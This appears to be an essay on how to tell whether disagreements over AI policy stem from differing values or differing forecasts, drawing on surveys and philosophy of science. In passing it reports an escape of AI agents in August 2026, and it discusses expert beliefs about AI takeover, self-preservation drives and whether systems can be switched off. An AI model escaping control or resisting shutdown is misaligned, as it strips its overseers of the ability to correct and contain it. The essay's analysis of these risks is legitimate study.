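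The survey also measured values more reliably than estimates. The regressions combined four closely related values questions into one score, which reduces the effect of careless or confused answers, but they often used a single question for an estimate. Even a question about the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent was ambiguous, because some respondents may have counted pensions and others not. Fuchs and colleagues warn that this "interpretation noise" can hide a real connection between estimates and policy views.

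A regression that adds the effects of values and forecasts can also miss how they interact. Suppose two economists agree that a gasoline tax would greatly reduce driving. One supports the tax because she wants cleaner air. The other opposes it because he wants to raise revenue with as little effect on behavior as possible. The forecast pushes their verdicts in opposite directions, so across many such people it would seem not to matter. The same problem can arise in AI policy, because the formula for a policy's value multiplies forecasts by weights. A forecast that a pause would delay superintelligence by ten years counts in favor of the pause for someone who fears a takeover and against it for someone who hopes for a cure for aging.

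One result fits poorly with Friedman's conjecture despite these problems. Labor economists largely agreed about how much unions raise wages, with the middle half of their estimates between 10 and 15 percent. Fuchs and colleagues credit H. Gregg Lewis, who spent years reconciling conflicting studies. Yet the middle half of their ratings for a law that would make it easier to form a union ran from 24 to 65. Values accounted for 36 percent of the variation in those ratings. (They did still disagree about whether unions make workers more productive.)

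### Were the "values" really values?

Whether the government should redistribute more income sounds much like a policy question. The study's working paper, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997), concedes that its values questions could also be called "meta" or "non-specific" policy preferences. An economist's answer to the redistribution question might depend on forecasts of how redistribution would affect crime, family stability or investment in children.

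Respondents to the survey considered redistribution twice, the second time on the assumption that it would not make the economy less efficient. Support rose by about 12 points among labor economists and 16 among public economists. This suggests that their first answers depended partly on how much they thought redistribution would reduce efficiency.

In the published version, Fuchs and colleagues say they aren't persuaded that the values questions merely measure general policy views, though they find this hard to test. They point out that policy views correlated more strongly with values than with one another. This is weak evidence, because an average of each economist's policy views would show the same pattern. The survey therefore shows that a general outlook predicted economists' policy views better than the specific estimates did, but it doesn't show how much of that outlook consisted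 of values.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong (revised September 2026), analyzes what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarized each guest's views and broke them into conclusions and supporting premises. For each task, a third model, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

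The models sorted the premises into five types. The examples below come from arguments about existential risk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom think the danger overstated:

| Type | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Past technologies always led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
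| Causal | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Untestable claims are religious speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.1% |

To find the root disagreements, the models compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They set aside the pairs in which one person could hold both conclusions, and looked for contradictory premises in the remaining 7,526. They counted a contradiction as a root if it would remain whichever other contradiction the speakers resolved.

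For example, the models found seven contradictions between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Three were root disagreements: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage from rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, such as whether built-in rules can keep AI obedient, depended on the first. Both men treated human extinction as unacceptable.

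For Ana and Ben, the factual, forecast and causal types would all count as forecasts or reasons for them. Together, these types made up 85 percent of the roots in the debate about existential risk. Predictions were even more important in the debate about jobs, where forecasts made up 47.8 percent of the roots and values only 6.7 percent.

Values played a larger part in the debate about AI companions. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is as good as comfort from a person, but he didn't dispute her results. Values accounted for 33.4 percent of contradictions in this debate, compared with 25.6 percent of premises, and definitions were also somewhat overrepresented among the contradictions. But the debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions,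 so both differences could be due to chance.

### Unstated values

People often leave their values unstated because they consider them obvious. In the podcast study, speakers left 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises unstated, but only about 5 percent of the forecasts. Language models had to infer the unstated evaluative premises from the rest of the argument.

Koçak and colleagues give two reasons to think they didn't overlook a conflict of values. The first is that their method includes inferred premises, so it can detect a clash between unstated values, as it did in the debate about companions. But the models infer whatever premise would make the speaker's argument coherent. If a guest warns about extinction, the inferred premise is probably that extinction would be bad, which nearly everyone accepts. That premise doesn't show whether the guest thinks extinction would be twice as bad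 as permanent tyranny or a thousand times as bad.

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk traced its participants' disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs. But the participants mainly gave probabilities for outcomes that the researchers had defined, and a study that collects only forecasts can't detect a dispute about values.

Human checks support the first stage of the podcast study more than the later ones. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check which contradictions were roots or how the models had classified them. For existential risk, both DeepSeek and Claude found the contradiction in about 74 percent of cases. When both found it, they agreed on its type about 85 percent of the time. This is reasonable agreement, but two models can make the same errors.

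The evaluative type also covers more than how to weigh outcomes. Andreessen's premise about extraordinary claims, for example, is about who has to prove what. If many of the 11.1 percent are like this, the guests' differences over how to weigh outcomes make up an even smaller share.

Because the shares count contradictions, they are a limited guide to how many disputes evidence would end. The comparison of Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio found four roots of disagreement. Two were causal questions: whether the gains from automation will be widely shared, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. The other two were whether the transition is desirable on balance, and whether it calls for urgent action even if most people benefit. Resolving the causal questions would remove half of the roots, but Altman and Dalio might still want different policies.

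### What AI experts believe and want

Field (2025) came closer to asking about policy in a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI and said when humanity should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible".

Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

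These beliefs were related to when people wanted AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. This fits Friedman's conjecture, since the statement is about what will happen if something goes wrong. But people who want AGI for other reasons may also find it easier to believe that it can be turned off.

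Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5 percent of the variation, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the term. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, but none clearly changed their views.

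The survey had one plainly moral statement, that some AI systems may have a welfare we should care about. Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed, and answers to this statement were only weakly related to respondents' other beliefs. Values may still affect when people want AGI, because someone can be unsure whether AI systems matter morally and still have strong views about whether to risk the lives of future generations for a cure for aging.

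The survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, so its sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

### Surveys about regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that covered both AI risk and regulation. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. Support for these measures was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

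The results on trust suggest that people consider what a policy would achieve. Someone who trusts the government probably expects it to enforce a ban competently and not abuse the power. But people may also say they trust an institution because they approve of what it stands for. The word "risk", like "concern" in the survey of AI researchers, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The same problem affects a question in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that asks respondents to place AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Two people could choose the middle, one expecting small benefits and small harms and the other expecting either utopia or extinction.

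Questions about regulation in general have a similar problem. According to the statistical model in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 93.4 percent of people who think current rules aren't strict enough support legal regulation of AI, as do 72.9 percent of those who think the rules are too strict. Since most people in both groups support regulation, we can't infer much from that support about whether they would support a pause.

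Agreement about priorities is also hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. People who agree with that statement may want opposite policies, as Amodei and Lifland do.

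Some questions combine a goal with one way of reaching it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a European panel on AI governance in which one of the priorities was to address the concentration of power through antitrust and open-source policies. An expert who fears concentrated power but thinks open models help attackers would have no good way to rate that priority.

### From disagreement about risk to disagreement about policy

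The economists' survey suggests that values contribute more to disagreement than forecasts do, while the studies of AI suggest the opposite. The difference in subject may explain this. Economists in 1996 had decades of research on wages and taxes, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so there is more room to disagree about what one would do. Economic policies also openly take from some people and give to others, while nearly everyone would lose if humanity died out.

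Another possible reason is that the researchers asked different questions. The economists rated policies, and most policies improve some things and worsen others. The podcast guests mostly argued about how likely a single disaster is. People can reveal different values only when they have to choose between things they care about. LeCun and Yampolskiy didn't have to weigh extinction against anything else, so their agreement that it is unacceptable doesn't show how either would weigh a lower risk of extinction against a higher risk of dictatorship.

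This matters for all three AI policies because each involves a trade-off of this kind. Ana and Ben's example of a pause showed that people can disagree widely about the size of a risk and still agree about how much a policy would change it. A study of their argument would correctly find that they disagree about forecasts, but it would miss the reason they want different policies.

The AI studies are still relevant to policy, because people who disagree about how AI works are likely to forecast different effects from the same policy. Someone who thinks that people can always turn AI off probably expects a pause to prevent few disasters, and someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable probably expects a pause to prevent more. Field's results are consistent with this. Forecasts therefore probably play more than a small part in disputes over AI policy. How large a part values play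 is much less certain, because the studies that found so little disagreement about values gave people few chances to express it.

### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would ask the same people to judge a specific policy, forecast its effects and say how much each outcome matters to them. The policy might be releasing a particular model's weights now rather than in six months. Respondents would also judge imaginary policies with stated effects, as citizens in Denver judged imaginary bullets, so that their forecasts didn't influence their answers about which outcomes matter. They would answer each important question in more than one form to reduce the noise found in the economists' survey.

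Fuchs and colleagues randomly varied the order of the questions for the labor economists and found that it made little difference, except that support for higher welfare payments was lower among those who had made the economic estimates first. Putting the estimates first also reduced the number of people who returned the questionnaire. An AI survey could vary the order in the same way and pay people enough that they finish.

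Researchers could then run a swap test on every pair of one supporter and one opponent of release. With 100 people on each side, there would be 10,000 pairs, and researchers could calculate the share in which forecasts, weights or both drive the opposite verdicts. The pairs wouldn't be independent, because each person appears in 100 of them. The podcast study handled this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs, and a survey could resample people.

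The researchers should also check whether each person's weights and forecasts predict that person's verdict. If they often don't, people may be objecting to something the outcomes don't cover, such as a violation of rights, or may have adopted their party's position without thinking about consequences.

Even this survey would have a weakness. Friedman noted that people are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit their preferences. If opponents of release raise their forecasts of misuse to justify a position they already hold, a swap test will wrongly blame the forecasts. An experiment can check for this by assigning the forecasts at random. Some respondents would judge release on the assumption that the supporters' typical forecasts are correct, and others on the assumption that the opponents' are. Here is an invented result:

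| Forecasts to assume | Support among those who favored release | Support among those who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' | 90% | 80% |
| Opponents' | 20% | 10% |

This dispute would be mainly about forecasts, because changing the forecasts moves both groups by 70 points, while the groups differ by only 10 points when they assume the same forecasts. If the top row were instead 90 and 30 percent, and the bottom row 70 and 10 percent, changing the forecasts would move each group by only 20 points, and the groups would still differ by 60 points under the same forecasts. Values would then be the most likely explanation, and the weights could show whether values account for the gap.

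Some respondents won't really accept forecasts they find absurd, so the researchers should ask them afterward what they assumed. Another group should answer the original question a second time, to show how much answers change by chance.

The choice of respondents also matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report of MIT's study of 272 experts, shows that 45 percent of those who named their employer worked at universities and only 4 percent at frontier AI companies. A survey about releasing or pausing models should include more of the people who make those decisions, as well as members of the public who would live with the results.

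Researchers would need to repeat the survey for each policy. Public economists' values predicted their views on welfare payments much better than their estimates did, but for school funding it was the other way around. Similarly, supporters and opponents of releasing a model might disagree mainly about forecasts, even if the dispute over a ten-year pause is mainly about values.

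## Where values and forecasts cannot be fully separated

A swap test assumes that Ana can say how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is, and that whoever supplies her forecasts can estimate its likelihood without judging how bad it would be. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this. Other critics object to policies for reasons unrelated to how bad or how likely an outcome is. The procedure can still be useful, but these objections change what Ana and Ben should ask and how much they should trust the answers.

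### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a company tests a model and announces that it is safe to release. No test can prove this, so someone at the company decided that the evidence was strong enough. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that such a decision always depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

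Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". It can justify a lower standard of evidence as well as a higher one. In *Values in Science*, for example, Douglas says that weaker evidence is often enough for a new treatment when the disease is usually fatal and has no other treatment.

If Rudner is right, "the model is safe" is partly a value judgment, and Ana can't simply use it as a forecast. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The same evidence might justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child, so no single verdict suits both the veterinarian and the doctor. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, each can weigh the consequences for their own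 patient. Ana and Ben's procedure likewise separates estimating probabilities from weighing consequences.

Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey admitted that this was a serious difficulty for his view, as was the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

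Schurz gives a better answer in *Hypothetical value judgements*, using the 2009 earthquake that killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court sentenced six earthquake experts to prison for giving the all-clear, though a later ruling acquitted them. Schurz thinks experts in this position should state the risk and explain what it means for people with different values. If the probability of a serious earthquake is $p$, leaving home is worthwhile for anyone who thinks that being at home during one would be more than $1/p$ times as bad as evacuating. This threshold is 200 at a risk of 0.5 percent and 100 at 1 percent. A mother who puts the ratio at 150 should therefore stay at 0.5 percent but leave at 1 percent, while a farmer who puts it at 80 because his animals need him should stay in both cases.

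Uncertainty about the probability turns the threshold into a range. If the risk is between 4 and 6 percent, the threshold is between about 17 and 25, and only people whose own ratio falls inside that range lack a clear answer. Schurz argues that any further layer of uncertainty makes no practical difference. This works well for earthquakes with a narrow range of estimates, but less well for AI catastrophe, where the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration said 0.1 percent and the worried group said 25 percent. Those figures give thresholds of 1,000 and 4, and a person may choose the higher probability estimate out of caution.

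Ana and Ben should therefore ask testers for numbers instead of verdicts such as "safe", "significant" or "little added harm", which depend on the tester's view of which mistakes matter. They should also ask for best guesses instead of "conservative" estimates. Suppose a tester's best guess is that release adds two points of misuse risk, but the tester reports three to be safe. Ana will then count caution twice, once in the forecast and again in the high weight she gives misuse.

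### Judgments inside the data

Values can affect research long before anyone writes a conclusion. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats the chemical dioxin for two years and then checked slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Classifying a doubtful slide as healthy risks making dioxin look safer than it is, while classifying it as cancerous risks burdensome and needless regulation. Officials used one of the later counts, which industry had sponsored, to weaken water standards in Maine.

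Tests of AI models involve similar choices. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about building a weapon, and 20 of the answers are clearly usable, 60 are useless and 20 are partly right. If the testers count the partly right answers as failures, forecasters conclude that release would add one point of misuse risk. If the testers count them as successes, the forecast is two points. With her original weights and a three-point reduction in concentration risk, Ana values release at +5 in the first case and −5 in the second. Ben values it at +25 and +20. The testers' choice therefore determines whether Ana judges release to be good or harmful. They may have made that choice because of their own view about which error is worse, and Ana may never learn that it changed her verdict.

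Schurz thinks researchers should mark borderline cases and exclude them. But excluding the 20 doubtful answers is also a choice, and it gives a success rate of 25 percent (20 out of 80). Ana learns more if researchers report that the rate lies between 20 and 40 percent. She can then see that her verdict depends on the doubtful answers and ask what an attacker could do with them.

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that this kind of openness can go far enough. He imagines advising a friend who wants to cross the road in front of a truck. The advice "You can make it" depends on both when the truck will arrive and how much worse it would be to get hit than to wait. The adviser may not know how much each consideration contributed, which Winsberg calls entanglement. He concludes that scientists can't isolate their values and pass them to someone else, and that the public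 can't pass its values to scientists that way either.

His main example is a model of what a minimum price for alcohol would do in South Africa. The modelers divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, the model could have shown whether the policy made the poorest tenth poorer. A researcher who cares a great deal about that tenth would want ten groups, while one who mainly wants to prevent deaths might worry that the extra detail would distract people from the lives saved. Modelers make a great many choices like this, and each involves preferences about consequences that may be years away.

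Winsberg's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to list every value behind a forecast, but Ana and Ben need much less than that. With their original forecasts, Ana's verdict depends only on whether she considers misuse more than one and a half times as bad as concentration, so it doesn't matter whether her ratio is 1.9 or 2.1. Rating imaginary policies, as people in Denver rated imaginary bullets, also removes most of the entanglement between weights and forecasts. Winsberg himself holds that the right decision problem would reveal a person's values.

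The forecasts remain a problem, because nobody can list all the choices behind them. Winsberg suggests involving the public in those choices, though he recognizes that the scientists would have to explain the options without adding their own preferences. Ana and Ben could instead each pick an analyst and have the two work separately from the same raw test results. If Ana reaches the same verdict with both sets of forecasts, the hidden choices probably don't affect it. If she reaches different verdicts, the analysts can trace where their work diverged.

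### Words that describe and judge

Peter warns in *The blurred line between facts and values* that value judgments enter political claims that people present as factual. They often enter through a single word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's best-known example of such a word was "cruel". Calling a ruler cruel describes what the ruler does and condemns it, and someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty would have trouble applying the word to new cases. Putnam didn't think facts and values were the same thing, and he complained, in a remark Winsberg quotes, that people often misheard him as saying so.

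Many terms used to describe AI risk include value judgments. "Misuse" implies that the use was wrong, so people may disagree about whether it covers an army that shuts down an enemy's power grid. Power concentration requires "unaccountable" control, and AI takeover has to happen "against humanity's will", which is hard to judge if AI systems first persuade most people to agree. "Legitimate" is even harder to apply. Ana and Ben could replace these words with a checklist of facts, such as whether the country holds elections and whether courts can overrule the leader. But they would have to decide what to include, and someone who cares most about property rights would write a different list.

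Mazur answers, in a chapter with Marino and Becker, that values need separating only if they are disputed and strong enough to affect a practical decision. Ana and Ben both think an attack that kills a million people is bad, so the disapproval in the word "misuse" causes no problem when they discuss such an attack. They need to separate the judgment in a word from the description only when they would apply the word to different cases.

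When Ana and Ben don't notice such a difference, a dispute about values can look like one about forecasts. Suppose they are considering a merger of all AI projects under an elected government. Both give AI takeover a weight of 40 and power concentration a weight of 20, and both expect the merger to lower takeover risk by one point. Ana expects it to raise concentration risk by five points, and Ben expects one. The merger is therefore worth −60 to her and +20 to him, and from a swap test they would conclude that their forecasts are the source of the disagreement.

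A referee then asks them to describe the futures they counted. Both expect a four-point rise in the chance that a government permanently controls all advanced AI but still holds fair elections, and a one-point rise in the chance of rulers whom nobody can vote out. Ana calls both of these unaccountable, while Ben uses the word only for the second. Once the two futures are listed separately, their forecasts are identical. Ana gives both futures a weight of 20, whereas Ben gives the first a weight of 0. The merger is still worth −60 to Ana and +20 to Ben, but the disagreement now comes from their weights. This reverses the earlier example, in which a forecast was hidden in the weight for takeover. Ackerman and Thierer's dispute over public ownership might change in the same way if they had to say which governments they count as accountable.

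### Forecasts that follow the verdict

People may also expect a policy to work badly because they already dislike it. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that the more immoral people considered an act, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. One of their studies had 1,567 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*. On capital punishment, stem cell research, condom promotion and forceful interrogation, moral opinions correlated moderately to strongly with beliefs about how well the policies worked. Opponents of stem cell research expected both more harm and smaller benefits from it. But a policy that does more harm doesn't necessarily have smaller benefits, since a technology can be both very dangerous and very useful.

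These correlations could mean that people judge policies by their consequences. To test this, Liu and Ditto had participants read an essay for or against capital punishment that discussed only whether it was right in itself. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) reports that participants who became more favorable to capital punishment after reading the essay also came to see more benefits and fewer drawbacks in it, while those who became less favorable did the opposite. The essays gave no information about benefits or drawbacks, so the moral judgment must have influenced the factual belief.

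Just thinking about values may have a similar effect. Barron, Becker and Huck ran an experiment with 1,863 Americans (*Motivated political reasoning*, 2025). One group of 385 rated their agreement with moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals", before judging factual claims, such as whether animals feel less pain than humans. Another group of 375 judged only the factual claims. Overall, the two groups' beliefs differed little (p = 0.09). But in the group that answered the moral questions first, people on the left and on the right had each moved toward the beliefs typical of their own side.

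This is awkward for Ana and Ben because their protocol puts weights before forecasts, and reversing the order would make it easier to tailor the weights to a verdict. The simplest precaution is to leave a few days between the two sets of questions and, in a group, to ask half the people for their forecasts first. If the order changes the result of the swap test, they shouldn't rely on that result.

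New evidence doesn't always correct a biased forecast. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1979 experiment with 24 students who favored the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. All of them read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. The researchers swapped the methods of the two studies for half the students. Whichever method was used, students judged the study that supported their view to be better, and after reading both, the two sides disagreed more than before. MacCoun also describes research on near misses with nuclear technology, after which opponents of the technology felt less safe and supporters felt safer. The escape of OpenAI's agents in August 2026 could easily have made opponents of AI feel less safe and supporters feel safer.

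Here is how biased forecasts can mislead a swap test. Suppose Ana and Ben would both conclude, if they had no stake in the answer, that release adds two points of misuse risk and removes three of concentration risk. In the second row, each has shaded the forecasts to suit their side:

| Forecasts of misuse and concentration | Ana | Ben | Ana's weights, Ben's forecasts | Ben's weights, Ana's forecasts |
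|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaded: +2 and −3 for both | −5 | +20 | −5 | +20 |
| Shaded: +4 and −1 for Ana, +0.5 and −4 for Ben | −35 | +37.5 | +15 | −10 |

The verdicts follow the weights in the first row but the forecasts in the second, so applying the test to the second row would imply that Ana and Ben should study misuse. If they both returned to the unshaded numbers after that research, they would still want opposite policies.

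Some checks can expose shading. The referee can ask about the same fact in connection with a different policy. Ana's estimate of how much a model helps someone build a virus should be the same whether the question is about releasing the model or about paying for a vaccine stockpile. The referee can also have both sides judge a study's design before they learn its results, which the students in the death-penalty experiment couldn't do. And the referee can ask forecasters who don't care about the policy to estimate the same quantities. If their estimates fall between Ana's and Ben's, the referee should rerun the test with those estimates.

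These checks can't prove bad faith. Someone with good evidence for a belief is right to be suspicious of a single study that contradicts it, and MacCoun accepts that treating evidence unequally can be reasonable if people are open about it. Neither side should assume that only the other is biased. Ringel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found similar political bias on the left and the right, and they add that expertise doesn't protect people from bias.

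### Objections that are not about outcomes

Ditto told the University of California writer Andy Murdock that almost everyone who thinks torture is wrong also thinks it doesn't work. But their beliefs about effectiveness may not decide their verdict. In surveys described in National Affairs' *Brutal truth*, hearing that evidence from torture might be fragmentary or outdated didn't persuade people to oppose torture. Support was 14 percent lower in one survey and 30 percent lower in another when people learned that torture often takes weeks or months, which they objected to as cruel.

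Many objections to AI policies also concern how people act rather than what happens afterward. Häggström complains, for example, that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent. Other objections are that people have a right to run whatever software they like, that a government has no authority to seize a company, and that developers have a duty not to put strangers at risk. In the power-line dispute, proof that the lines were harmless would not have answered the farmers who didn't want to sell their land.

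A belief in rights is hard to capture by adding "someone violates a right" to the list of outcomes and giving it a weight. Winsberg suggests in a footnote that a person who thinks an act is forbidden can be described as giving it infinitely negative utility. On that description, Ana would have to reject even a policy that was certain to prevent human extinction if it made a violation slightly more likely, and few people who believe in rights would go that far.

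A finite weight fails for another reason. Suppose Ana thinks that a company mustn't expose the public to a serious risk without its consent. If her company did this once, it would stop two rivals from doing the same. Let $w$ be the weight of each violation. The policy adds one violation and prevents two, so its value is

$$V = -w\,(1-2) = +w,$$

which is positive however large $w$ is. The formula tells Ana to commit the violation, and the worse she thinks violations are, the more strongly it does so. Yet she may believe that her company has a duty not to do this itself, whatever its rivals do. She could limit the outcome to violations by her own company, but the formula would then tell the company to violate consent today in order to avoid doing it twice next year.

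It is better to record such objections separately, as constraints on what anyone may do. Each entry should say whom the constraint binds, what would satisfy it, and whether the alternative policy breaks it too:

| Constraint | Policy it counts against | What might satisfy it | Does the alternative also break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't put the public at serious risk without consent | Releasing a dangerous model | Approval by an elected legislature | Perhaps, if withholding exposes people to a risk of tyranny |
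| Don't stop people from running software they choose | A ban on open weights | Limiting the ban to models that fail a safety test | No |
| Don't seize a company without legal authority | A forced merger | A law that provides for compensation | No |

When both policies break the same constraint, as the last column often shows, that constraint can't be used to choose between them. People then have to compare the policies' outcomes or look for a third policy.

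Ana should also say whether any benefit could override her constraint. Suppose testing has convinced both her and Ben that release would add only one point of misuse risk. The formula now gives release a value of +5 by her weights, but she still opposes it because no legislature has approved it. She says she would drop this objection only if release did at least as much good as removing eight points of misuse risk, which is worth +80 by her weights and +40 by Ben's. Release is worth only +25 to Ben, so he would also oppose it if he accepted her constraint. Swapping only weights or forecasts would not reveal this, because release has a positive value in every combination. A swap test should therefore exchange constraints as well.

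People sometimes invoke principles selectively. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 others. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a Black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and they appealed to the rule against killing mainly in the second case. In another study, conservatives were more forgiving when American military action killed civilians than when Iraqi action did. The referee can check for this by applying each person's constraint to a policy that person favors. For example, if Ana favors a ten-year pause, she should say whether it needs the consent of people who might die waiting for a cure.

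### Signs that the separation has failed

Any of these is a reason to go back over the questions before trusting a diagnosis:

- The formula gives Ana a positive value, but she opposes the policy. The list may be missing an outcome or a constraint.
- All her forecasts favor her side, and she can't name a single drawback of her preferred policy.
- Her estimate of the same fact changes when the referee asks about a different policy.
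- Evidence changes her forecast, and she immediately offers a new reason for the old verdict.
- She and Ben agree on everything that happens in an imaginary case but disagree about whether it counts as "misuse" or "takeover".
- The sign of a result depends on how a tester classified doubtful cases.
- One side insists that the dispute is purely about values and won't give any forecasts. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog suggests that people often do this with new technologies because the factual questions are so hard.
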